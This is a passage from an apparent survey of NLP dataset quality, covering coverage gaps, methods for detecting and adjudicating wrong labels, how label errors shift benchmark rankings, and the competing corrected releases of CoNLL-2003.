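Coverage can also be too narrow within a single field of a record. MultiWOZ contains more than 10,000 conversations in which one crowd worker plays a customer and another plays an assistant who finds hotels, restaurants and trains. After each turn, a system has to list everything settled so far, such as the day of travel and the destination. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* that "cambridge" was the destination in half of the train conversations, although 13 destinations were possible.

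They measured how evenly the values of each field were spread with normalised entropy:

H = Σ r<sub>i</sub> log<sub>R</sub>(1/r<sub>i</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the share of value i, and R is the number of possible values. H is 0 if the field always has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. Cambridge makes up half of the train destinations, but the field still scored 0.75, which looks fairly even, because the other 12 towns share the rest. A second measure, log<sub>R</sub>(1/r), uses only the share r of the most common value. For train destinations it gives log<sub>13</sub>(2), or about 0.27, which makes the dominance of Cambridge easier to see. Days of the week scored 0.999 on the first measure, probably because the builders made them up when they wrote the customers' tasks.

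A system can learn to guess the common value. In one conversation, the customer had mentioned only Wednesday, but a system called SimpleTOD added Cambridge as the destination. This guess would often be correct on an ordinary test set, because half of its train journeys probably go to Cambridge too.

To stop a system from scoring well by memorising names, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test conversations with names from another dataset that did not occur in the training data. "Bridge guest house", for example, became "best western of long beach". They tested one system, built on the language model BART, and its joint goal accuracy, the share of turns for which every field is right, fell from 56% to 27%. The system sometimes gave the name of a hotel from the training data that nobody in the conversation had mentioned.

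The system had clearly memorised names, but the test does not show that the uneven distribution was the cause. If the training data had mentioned all 13 towns equally often, the replacement names would still have been new. Joint goal accuracy also exaggerates the damage, because one wrong hotel name makes the whole turn count as wrong even if the other fields are right. A tester could isolate the effect of the imbalance by comparing accuracy on journeys to Cambridge with accuracy on journeys to towns that are rare in the training data.

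Qian and colleagues left the training data unchanged. They argue that the imbalance isn't strictly an error, since it partly reflects real preferences and can help a system that has little data to learn from.

### Unseen combinations and new topics

Some dataset builders split their data so that the test set includes unfamiliar inputs. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) did this for *ToTTo*, a dataset for systems that write a sentence about highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. They identified each table by its set of row and column headers, such as year, competition and venue. If a set occurred in the development or test split and no more than five times in the training data, they removed the training examples with that set, about 11,000 in all. As a result, half of the 7,700 test items had a set of headers that did not occur in the training data.

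The table compares the two halves for the system with the best overall score, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. PARENT is an overlap score that also takes the input table into account. Raters judged whether each sentence was faithful to the input table.

| Measure | Seen headers | Unseen headers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.7 | 35.1 |
| PARENT | 58.4 | 46.8 |
| System's sentences rated faithful | 81.1% | 66.6% |
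| Human references rated faithful | 96.5% | 91.4% |

BLEU was a third lower on unseen headers and PARENT a fifth lower. Gehrmann and colleagues describe the results on unseen combinations as more than 60% lower, but both of these drops are smaller than that. Part of the decline comes from the tables, because the human references were also less faithful in the unseen half. A version of the system pretrained only on books fell from 78.7% to 74.2% in the faithfulness ratings, no more than the references did. Its BLEU score fell as much as the other version's, so overlap scores alone would have overstated how much worse it performed on new tables.

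ToTTo covers an open range of topics, but sport and countries make up 53% of it, leaving a long tail of rarer topics. One table listed the capacities of the Microdrive, a miniature hard disk that IBM extended to 512 megabytes and 1 gigabyte in 2000. The system generated the sentence "there were 512 microdrive models in 2000: 1 gigabyte." *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) describes a later, larger model that improved BLEU by 5.5 points overall and by 6.6 on unseen headers, slightly narrowing the gap between the two scores.

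Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* that no test input in the restaurant dataset E2E occurs in the training or development data, even if restaurant names are ignored. The test inputs are also longer, averaging 6.9 facts against 5.5 in training. If a system does worse on this test set, either the new combinations or the extra facts could be the reason. ToTTo's design is more informative because it includes familiar inputs for comparison.

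A split only rearranges data the builders have already collected, so it can't test a topic that didn't exist at the time. Mille and colleagues collected news articles about COVID-19 with the scripts that had produced XSum and the German and Spanish parts of MLSum, another summarisation dataset. Systems trained on the original articles, which all predate the pandemic, scored almost 40% lower on the new ones than on the ordinary test sets. Gehrmann and colleagues re-analysed the released results for 33 models with a different measure and also found consistently lower scores on the new articles.

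The direction of this result is well supported, but its size is hard to interpret. The 40% is a drop in BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of its reference. Mille and colleagues note that BERTScore usually lies between 0.9 and 1, so such a large drop may mean that the references had also changed, for example because the news sites had altered their page layout. Checking the new references by hand, as in the previous section, would have helped to settle this. These articles also no longer test unfamiliar topics, since any recent model has been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19. Such a test needs new articles for each generation of models.

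Collecting new test items is worthwhile even when the topic stays the same. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compares scores on randomly chosen test items with scores on new samples for seven tasks, and finds that random splits consistently underestimate the error. In one task, BERT avoided 80% of the errors that random guessing would make on a random split, but only 45% on new data from the same domain. In four of the seven tasks, even splits designed to be as hard as possible gave higher scores than new samples did.

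### Languages and dialects

The widest coverage gaps are between languages. Gehrmann and colleagues looked at 20 papers from 2021 that proposed summarisation methods and found that two of the 27 datasets used were not in English. Summarisation research at the time was therefore mostly about summarising English, and the two most popular datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, contain only the English of American and British news sites.

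Dialects receive even less attention. Gehrmann and colleagues cite several studies in which language-understanding systems did worse on text with features of African American Vernacular English. They found no popular text-generation dataset suitable for measuring such a difference.

Machine-translating an English benchmark is a cheap way to add a language, but it may not produce a usable test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) audited 12 Icelandic benchmarks, most of them used by one or both of the language's two public leaderboards. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, sorted a sample from each benchmark into valid items, items with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and items that were wrong, severely flawed or clearly machine-translated. The table shows results for the machine-translated or machine-written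 benchmarks that nobody had systematically corrected.

| Benchmark | How it was made | Items sampled | Rated valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0% |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | under 10% |
| ARC, first version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% |
| ARC, second version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model | 250 | under 50% |

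By contrast, the researchers found no severely flawed items in their sample of WinoGrande, a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted. A set of questions written by a language model and corrected by people was also much better than MultiWikiQA.

The same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated both versions of ARC, so how a builder uses a model matters. One item in the first version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Adaptation introduced errors of its own in the second version, which gives people Icelandic names. Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process he invented.

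The researchers knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They also agreed poorly on some samples, although on HellaSwag they disagreed only about how serious the faults were. They did not test whether the faults change the ranking of models, and one of the leaderboards appears not to publish scores on its HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC translations. Newer models may translate better. These limitations do not justify using a benchmark in which three native readers could not find any valid items.

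Better translation would close only part of the coverage gap. ARC includes a question about why Nevada gets so little rain, and even a perfect translation of it would test what American schools teach. Text by native speakers can be narrow too. ScaLA, a test in which a model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, takes most of its Icelandic sentences from speeches in parliament. Some contain the note "Speaker rings", which marks where the chair cut a speech short. ScaLA's builders created the ungrammatical sentences automatically by deleting or swapping words, and checked a sample only in Danish. Some of the Icelandic sentences are still grammatical after the change.

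A quality check has to cover more than style. MultiWikiQA covers 306 languages. Crowd workers rated its Icelandic questions 2.68 out of 3 for fluency on average, but they were told to ignore whether the questions could be answered. One Icelandic question asks which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, though the accompanying article never mentions him. A dataset card that reported only the fluency score would make the Icelandic questions look reliable.

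### Whether to balance the data

Once an audit finds a rare type of example, the dataset's builder can add more until it is as common as the other types, or keep the proportions found in real use. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) sets out the arguments for both.

The case for adding examples is that most features of language are rare, and models learn rare ones slowly. Rogers cites an experiment in which the model RoBERTa learned English irregular verbs from fewer than 10 million words or parts of words. After 30 billion, it still struggled with the rules that limit which part of a sentence a question can be about. Waiting for such sentences to turn up in ordinary text is therefore inefficient. The natural mix of examples may also be wrong for the purpose. Most questions people ask in daily life are about things like the time and the weather, and a dataset with the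 same mix would be of little use for building a question-answering system.

Rogers quotes Goldberg's objection that some models should reflect how people actually use language. Rogers accepts this for research that describes a population, such as a study of prejudice on a website, where removing the offensive comments would defeat the purpose. A harder objection is that somebody has to decide which types count, and neither linguistics nor social science has an agreed list. Rogers replies that dataset builders also make a choice when they take whatever text is easiest to collect.

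For test data, labelling each item by type removes much of the conflict. Suppose a type makes up 2% of real inputs, and a system gets 60% of those inputs right and 95% of the rest. It would score 94.3% on a test set with natural proportions and 77.5% on one split evenly between the two groups. Anyone who knows the two separate scores and the 2% can calculate either figure. A builder can therefore collect as many rare items as a reliable score requires and still report the average for real use. This works for accuracy, which is a simple average over items, but not for F1 or BLEU.

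Mille and colleagues add that the extra items should be realistic examples of rare types. Items chosen only because a model fails on them may be so artificial that success on them has no practical value.

For training data the choice is harder, because one set of proportions has to serve every input. Balancing can help with some inputs and hurt with others, as filtering SNLI did. Rogers considers it an open question whether changing the data or the training method works better for rare cases, and points out that either approach needs a test set in which someone has identified those cases. She asks builders to document the proportions they choose. If they have added rare items to a test set, they also have to record how common each type is in real use, because later users can't calculate the average result for real use without it.

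## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Adding rare items to a dataset does little good if their gold labels are wrong. Reviewers usually look for wrong labels by picking out suspect items and deciding whether each label should change. They can choose the items by random audit, by comparing labels with a trained model's predictions, by looking at questions that strong models fail, or by having a panel of language models relabel the data. Only a random audit lets them estimate how common errors are in the whole dataset. The other methods find errors with less work, but nobody checks the items they pass over.

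### Random audits

An auditor draws items at random, has competent people relabel them under the guidelines, and counts the wrong labels. If 15 of 300 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If 1% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no wrong labels about 5% of the time, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is 0.049. An auditor who finds none in a sample that size can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this limit, so a sample of 100 with no errors only rules out rates above about 3%.

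*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that the samples used to estimate error rates tended to be too small. For instance, five errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Random audits are also an inefficient way to correct a dataset. At an error rate of 3%, reviewers have to read about 33 items for each error they find.

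### Disagreement between a classifier and the label

Confident learning, introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), compares each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on the same dataset. It suits tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and has five steps:

1. Divide the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part and have it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat this until every item has a probability for each label from a classifier that did not train on that item.
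2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it over the items that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold.
3. Count the items labelled i whose probability for label j reaches j's threshold. If an item reaches several thresholds, use the most probable label. The counts form a table of given labels against likely true labels.
4. Rescale the table to match the number of items with each given label, then convert it to proportions. The diagonal holds the items whose given and likely true labels agree, so the estimated error rate is 1 minus the sum of the diagonal.
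5. Calculate each item's margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Flag the items with the lowest margins, as many as the estimated number of errors.

Suppose a review is labelled negative, but the classifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the threshold for "positive" is 0.8, step 3 counts the review as probably positive. Its margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which puts it near the top of the list of suspected errors.

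Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets, three of them text. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the largest datasets, and chose the given label, the classifier's label, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it.

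| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked | Counted as errors | Majority chose the classifier's label | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (newsgroup posts by topic) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 22 | 1.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 302 | 3.9% |

Northcutt and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the classifier had not flagged. But they also define errors broadly. In 552 of the 725 IMDB cases, no answer won a majority, so people may simply disagree about many of these reviews. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 cases, or 0.7% of the dataset.

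The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items on average across the ten datasets, but the rate varied greatly. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they confirmed only 54 of 275. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised, possibly because the method assumes that mislabelling depends only on an item's true class. Some items are much harder to label than others in their class, so a low margin may mean only that the item is unusual.

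### Reviewing the items that strong models fail

For question-answering datasets, reviewers can give every item to a strong model and examine the answers marked wrong. The model may be mistaken, but the gold label may also be wrong, the question may be faulty, or the grading program may have rejected a correct answer because it was worded differently.

Checking only the items a model fails gives a minimum error rate for the dataset's answer keys. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 items, and reviewers find that 40 of those failures have wrong keys. The dataset's error rate is then at least 4% (40 of 1,000), and the 40% figure applies only to the failures. The overall rate could be higher than 4%, because the model may have given the same wrong answer as the key on some of the other 900 items. To estimate how much higher, the reviewers can check a random 300 of the 900. If they find no wrong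 keys, the 900 probably contain at most nine, so the overall error rate is probably between 4% and about 5%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this kind of review in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to revise 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong labels and removed faulty questions. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a perfect score should be possible. The table shows six of them.

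| Benchmark | Task | Items in the sample | Removed | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| TabFact | Checking statements against a table | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a passage | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several passages | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 250 | 41 | 6 |
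| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 200 | 5 | 0 |

In the 14 benchmarks that contain only text, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabelled 26, so most of the faults were in the questions rather than the labels. One arithmetic problem describes ten cattle stalls and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". A SQuAD2.0 question asks, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a crowd worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make the original question unanswerable. Many of the removed reading questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer.

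Vendrow and colleagues point out that these counts are minimums, because all the models may match a wrong key or interpret an ambiguous question the same way. This kind of review is especially likely to miss items that models have memorised.

Clean answer keys make it possible to study models' rare mistakes. If a model scores 95% and about 5% of the keys might be wrong, a developer can't tell whether the model still has weaknesses. On the revised benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that most models of early 2025 failed a question about a pen used to stir coffee, which asked whether "it" in "it got full of ink" refers to the coffee or the pen. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time on one type of question.

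Newer models still make mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every attempt. A dataset with wrong reference answers for 5% of its questions could not have measured such small differences between high scores.

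### Panels of language-model judges

A panel of language models can relabel a dataset without being trained on it, so reviewers can use this method on datasets too small to train a classifier. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* on four datasets from the TRUE collection. Each item in TRUE pairs a source text with a generated text, and the label records whether the source supports the generated text. One of the four datasets, MNBM, consists of Maynez and colleagues' judgements of XSum summaries.

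The panel combined four language models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B) with four prompts. The researchers averaged the probabilities the models gave each label and took the more probable label as the panel's answer. Two of them then judged every item where the panel's answer differed from the original label, without seeing either, and discussed the items on which their judgments differed. Each dataset contributed 160 items.

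| Dataset | Type of text | Panel disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower limit for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but the panel gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and the researchers agreed with the panel.

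Overall, the label was wrong in slightly fewer than half of the disagreements, so accepting every change the panel suggested would have damaged the data. But when the panel's confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The researchers did not recheck labels the panel agreed with, so the error rates could be higher than the table shows.

They also tried the method on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that both crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They treated the crowd's ratings as the labels to check and the experts' as correct, and looked only at cases where a new panel differed from the crowd by more than one point. Again, the more confident the panel was, the more often the experts sided with it. This is good evidence for the method because the experts had rated the summaries before anyone ran the panel.

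Reviewing every flagged item in training data by hand may cost too much. Nahum and colleagues found that automatically removing these items or switching their labels improved trained models by up to 4%. Switching labels automatically is much riskier in a test set, because every system is then scored against any new mistakes.

### Deciding which labels to change

Settling the suspect cases is called adjudication. Reviewers need written guidelines before they start, or they may change a label in one item and keep it in a similar one. If they find a case the guidelines don't cover, they should add a rule and recheck the items they have already judged. They should also record the evidence for each change, such as a calculation or a passage from the source, so others can check it.

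Jin and Zhu (2026) describe a detailed procedure of this kind in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. A text-to-SQL system turns an English question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases, and the gold label is a query written by a person. The team audited BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of the popular BIRD benchmark, and the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items whose gold queries are public.

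An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tested parts of each gold query against the database and reported any problems. Two researchers independently checked each reported problem, and the full team of four discussed any disagreements. The team then searched other items for the same kinds of mistake. One BIRD question, for example, asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its gold query uses the K-12 column, which includes kindergarten. One Spider gold query gives a latitude and longitude in the wrong order.

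One audit found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the Spider items it checked. An earlier audit by experts at Arcwise had put the rate for the same BIRD set at 32.3%. The newer figures include ambiguous questions, so the share of gold queries that are definitely wrong must be lower. Even so, the rates are remarkable because both benchmarks had been through quality control. BIRD's builders had used independent annotators and expert review. Spider's builders had corrected 45% of items in one round of checks and 5% in the next.

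The team calculated that 83% of the agent's flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider were right, but the reviewers who judged them had read the arguments in the agent's reports, which probably influenced them. Nahum and colleagues' test was fairer because their experts saw neither the panel's label nor the original one. The agent also missed about one in seven of the errors that Arcwise had found. A practical compromise is for reviewers to record their own judgement before reading the agent's report.

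Competent people still disagree about some items after reading the guidelines and the evidence. Changing the label on such an item replaces one defensible answer with another, so these items need their own category. Klie and colleagues point out that it is often easier to decide that a label is wrong than to identify a single true one. Reviewers can agree, for example, that a sarcastic film review is not neutral while still disagreeing about whether it is positive.

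Klie and colleagues found that dataset builders usually adjudicate by majority vote, and that only three of the datasets they studied used a statistical model to combine the annotators' answers. A majority vote produces the same gold label whether the annotators split 3–2 or all agreed. If the builder releases the individual votes, later users can at least tell which votes were close.

Of the 591 papers, 314 reported that people had annotated or checked the data. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as good or excellent in most papers and subpar in 30%. Papers rarely mentioned training annotators, running a pilot study or working in rounds with corrections between them. They often reported how well annotators agreed without explaining what the figure meant for the data. The ratings depend on what each paper reports, so some dataset builders may have done more checking than they described.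 The BIRD audit also shows that many errors can remain even when the described procedure is sound.

### How wrong labels change a ranking

Wrong labels lower the scores of good systems, but this alone doesn't change their order. The order changes when some systems reproduce the wrong labels more often than others. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong. Model A answers 98% of the 950 correctly labelled items correctly and never matches a wrong label, so it scores 931. Model B answers only 96% of those items correctly, for 912 points, but it also matches 30 of the wrong labels and scores 942. The benchmark ranks B 11 points ahead, although A is better.

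A leads by 19 points on the correctly keyed items, so B overtakes it only if B matches at least 20 more wrong keys than A does. Models with close scores are therefore the most likely to change places. A model might match wrong keys because its training data contained the same systematic errors, because it memorised the test, or because it reproduces a misconception the annotators held.

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues tested whether wrong labels change how models rank on two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking, but larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on those images once the labels were corrected. When the researchers raised the proportion of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test set by 6 percentage points, a small network, ResNet-18, overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected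 labels. The benchmarks were thus less stable than they appeared, but the word "destabilize" in the paper's title refers to what would happen with more errors than these two datasets contained.

Jin and Zhu found that correcting BIRD, which had far more errors, changed scores much more. They drew 100 items at random from the full development set of 1,534, corrected them, and ran all 16 open-source agents from BIRD's public leaderboard on both versions. The relative change in scores ranged from −7% to 31%, and agents moved up or down by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

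With 100 items, each item counts for one percentage point, so a few can change the order of agents with similar scores. To check whether the small sample explained the result, the team compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. The agents' ranking on the 100 original items had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with their ranking on the corrected versions of the same 100 items. With only 16 agents, 0.32 is too low to distinguish from no relationship. The small sample alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes. But the team had also corrected unclear questions and background notes, so part of the improvement may come from better instructions rather than better gold labels.

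### The revisions of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes it as a test at the frontier of human knowledge. Few people are qualified to check answers at this level. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, reported that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

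In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba then reviewed the whole dataset. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They found that 668 items needed no change. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose or combined them. The corrections had to change as little as possible and keep the original aim of the question. The team revised 1,143 items this way and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

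Not all 1,143 revised items had wrong answers, because in some only the explanation changed. The scores give a rough idea of how many revisions affected the test. The table shows the full set and the items whose question or answer changed separately, and it covers only questions without images.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
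| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed items and 10 on the full set, so the changed items must make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. Roughly a quarter of the questions or answers therefore needed a correction that could affect a score. The corrections raised every model's score on the full set by a similar amount, 8 to 12 points, so the order of the models stayed the same, apart from a tie that the revision broke.

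Some of the revisions are debatable. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question is how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware calculates the two models' probabilities in slightly different ways. The revised answer is always, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original as a description of real systems. The question would have been clearer if it had specified whether it was about theory or practice.

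Zhai and colleagues classified an item as uncertain if experts disagreed, if the answer depended on unusual assumptions, or if they lacked the expertise to check it. About two thirds to three quarters of the engineering and humanities questions that had not passed the first stage remained uncertain. Each uncertain item has a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, so another team can continue the work.

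HLE's makers have since produced a smaller version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index in October 2026 and now classes the original as a legacy test. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* (2026) describes HLE-Diamond as a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, because a higher score on HLE-Diamond could come from better answer keys or from a different mix of questions.

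FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written and checked by expert mathematicians, had similar trouble. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the dataset. The 42% may include less serious errors, so it doesn't show that the first review missed many fatal ones.

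### Whether correction favours the models that help with it

When reviewers check only the items where a model disagrees with the label, each correction they accept removes an error that was wrongly counted against the model. Wrong labels that the model reproduced stay in the dataset and are still scored as correct answers. Nahum and colleagues report that correcting labels raised language models' measured performance by up to 15%. Part of that increase came from the study's design, because the researchers reconsidered only labels that a panel of models had rejected, so the panel's own score could not fall.

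The choice of model can even change which model ranks first. In the earlier example, A matches none of the 50 wrong keys and B matches 30. The table assumes that each model answers correctly whenever it doesn't match a wrong key, and that reviewers correct every wrong key they see.

| Model used to pick suspects | Wrong keys corrected | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 931 | 942 |
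| B | 20 | 951 | 962 |
| A | 50 | 981 | 932 |

If the reviewers use B, they correct 20 keys in good faith and B stays ahead, whereas if they use A, they find all 50 errors and A takes a lead of 49 points. They can't know in advance which model matches fewer wrong keys, so they should use several models from different developers and inspect any item that at least one model fails. They should also check a random sample of the items that every model passes, because those may contain errors that all the models share.

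Models can also influence how people correct an item. Reviewers who read a model's proposed answer may accept its interpretation of an ambiguous question, and other models trained on similar data may interpret it the same way. The results in HLE-Verified fit this concern, since all seven models scored higher on the changed items than on the revised dataset as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, answered 43% of the changed items correctly and 29% overall.

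Other explanations are possible. The repairable questions may have been easier, and the full set still contains uncertain items whose keys may be wrong. Because models were used in the checking, reviewers may also have been more likely to notice an error when a model had already given the right answer. This would raise scores on the changed items even if every correction was right.

The revision shows no sign of favouring Alibaba's own models. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full set, where gains ranged from 7.8 to 11.5. A stricter test would compare each model's gain on corrections it helped find with its gain on the other corrections. Reviewers can make this test possible by recording which models flagged each item, what those models answered, and whether the person who made the decision had seen the answers.

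## Releasing a corrected version that others can compare with

A corrected label helps other researchers only if they can tell which version of a dataset a score comes from and how the versions differ. This can be hard to tell. For CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters articles in which systems find and classify names, at least five teams have released corrected versions of the English part, and those versions conflict with one another.

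### Five corrections of CoNLL-2003

The original annotators followed guidelines from the Message Understanding Conference (MUC), an earlier series of evaluations. For *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) had two trained annotators check every test sentence, then reviewed each sentence where the annotators and the original labels did not all agree. They corrected 186 of the 3,453 sentences, including one in which China was labelled as a person, and released the result as CoNLL++. They did not change the training and development splits.

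ReCoNLL followed in 2020. According to Rueda and colleagues, its makers looked for names labelled differently in the training and test splits, and changed 105 labels and ten sentence breaks in the test split.

The same year, *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reported 1,320 wrong labels among the 35,089 in all three splits. Some were plain mistakes, such as "Wednesday" labelled as an organisation. Others arose because a program had split the text in the wrong place, so that "Berlin" and "Grand Prix" fell into different sentences and counted as two names. Rueda and colleagues call the corrected version CoNLL-CODAIT, after the IBM centre where several of the team worked.

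Rücker and Akbik (2023) started from that version to build CleanCoNLL and linked names to their Wikipedia pages as evidence for the labels. A link from "William Hill" to the company's page, for example, shows that the name does not refer to a person in that sentence. CleanCoNLL changes 7% of the original labels overall and 9.4% in the test split.

To build CoNLL#, Rueda and colleagues compared the first three corrected versions and resolved the differences between them by hand, again only in the test split. They also fixed many errors that the earlier teams had missed. In 43 of the 59 sports tables, for instance, a false sentence break split the headline somewhere between its 16th and 20th characters.

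The table shows how many token labels in the test split differ between each pair of versions. It leaves out CleanCoNLL, which appeared while CoNLL# was under review.

| | CoNLL++ | ReCoNLL | CoNLL-CODAIT | CoNLL# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 309 | 105 | 565 | 457 |
| CoNLL++ | | 276 | 544 | 261 |
| ReCoNLL | | | 599 | 360 |
| CoNLL-CODAIT | | | | 494 |

Even the two most cautious versions, CoNLL++ and ReCoNLL, differ on 276 labels. CoNLL++ changed 309 labels and ReCoNLL changed 105, so they would differ on only 204 if CoNLL++ contained all of ReCoNLL's changes. They have at most 69 changes in common ((309 + 105 − 276) / 2). Rueda and colleagues examined all 276 differences and sided with CoNLL++ in 69% of cases and with ReCoNLL in 27%. They judged both wrong in the other ten cases.

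CoNLL-CODAIT differs from CoNLL++ almost as much as it differs from the original. Missed errors explain some of this, but Reiss and colleagues also changed some labelling rules.

### Repairing labels or changing the rules

Under the MUC guidelines, a local team named after its town is an organisation, but a national team named after its country is a location, so both names are locations in a report that Japan beat Syria in the Asian Cup. The original annotators labelled such names correctly under their own guidelines, so Wang and colleagues and Rueda and colleagues kept the labels. Reiss and colleagues changed them to organisations, and Rücker and Akbik also label national teams that way. Rueda and colleagues concede that labelling national teams as organisations spares systems an arbitrary distinction, but it differs from the guidelines.

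Fixture lists pose a harder problem. In entries such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", the original annotators labelled the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location. Wang and colleagues found only one exception in more than 100 cases. Under the rule for local teams, Buffalo should also be an organisation, so the annotators seem to have consistently departed from the guidelines. Wang and colleagues kept these labels because they were consistent and, in their view, generally followed the guidelines.

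The test split has 41 of these entries, and the training split has the same labelling pattern. Rueda and colleagues argue that a corrector should change all such labels throughout the dataset or none of them. Reiss and colleagues corrected all three splits and changed every such label. Rueda and colleagues changed none because they corrected only the test split, and a system would then have lost points for reproducing a pattern in its training data.

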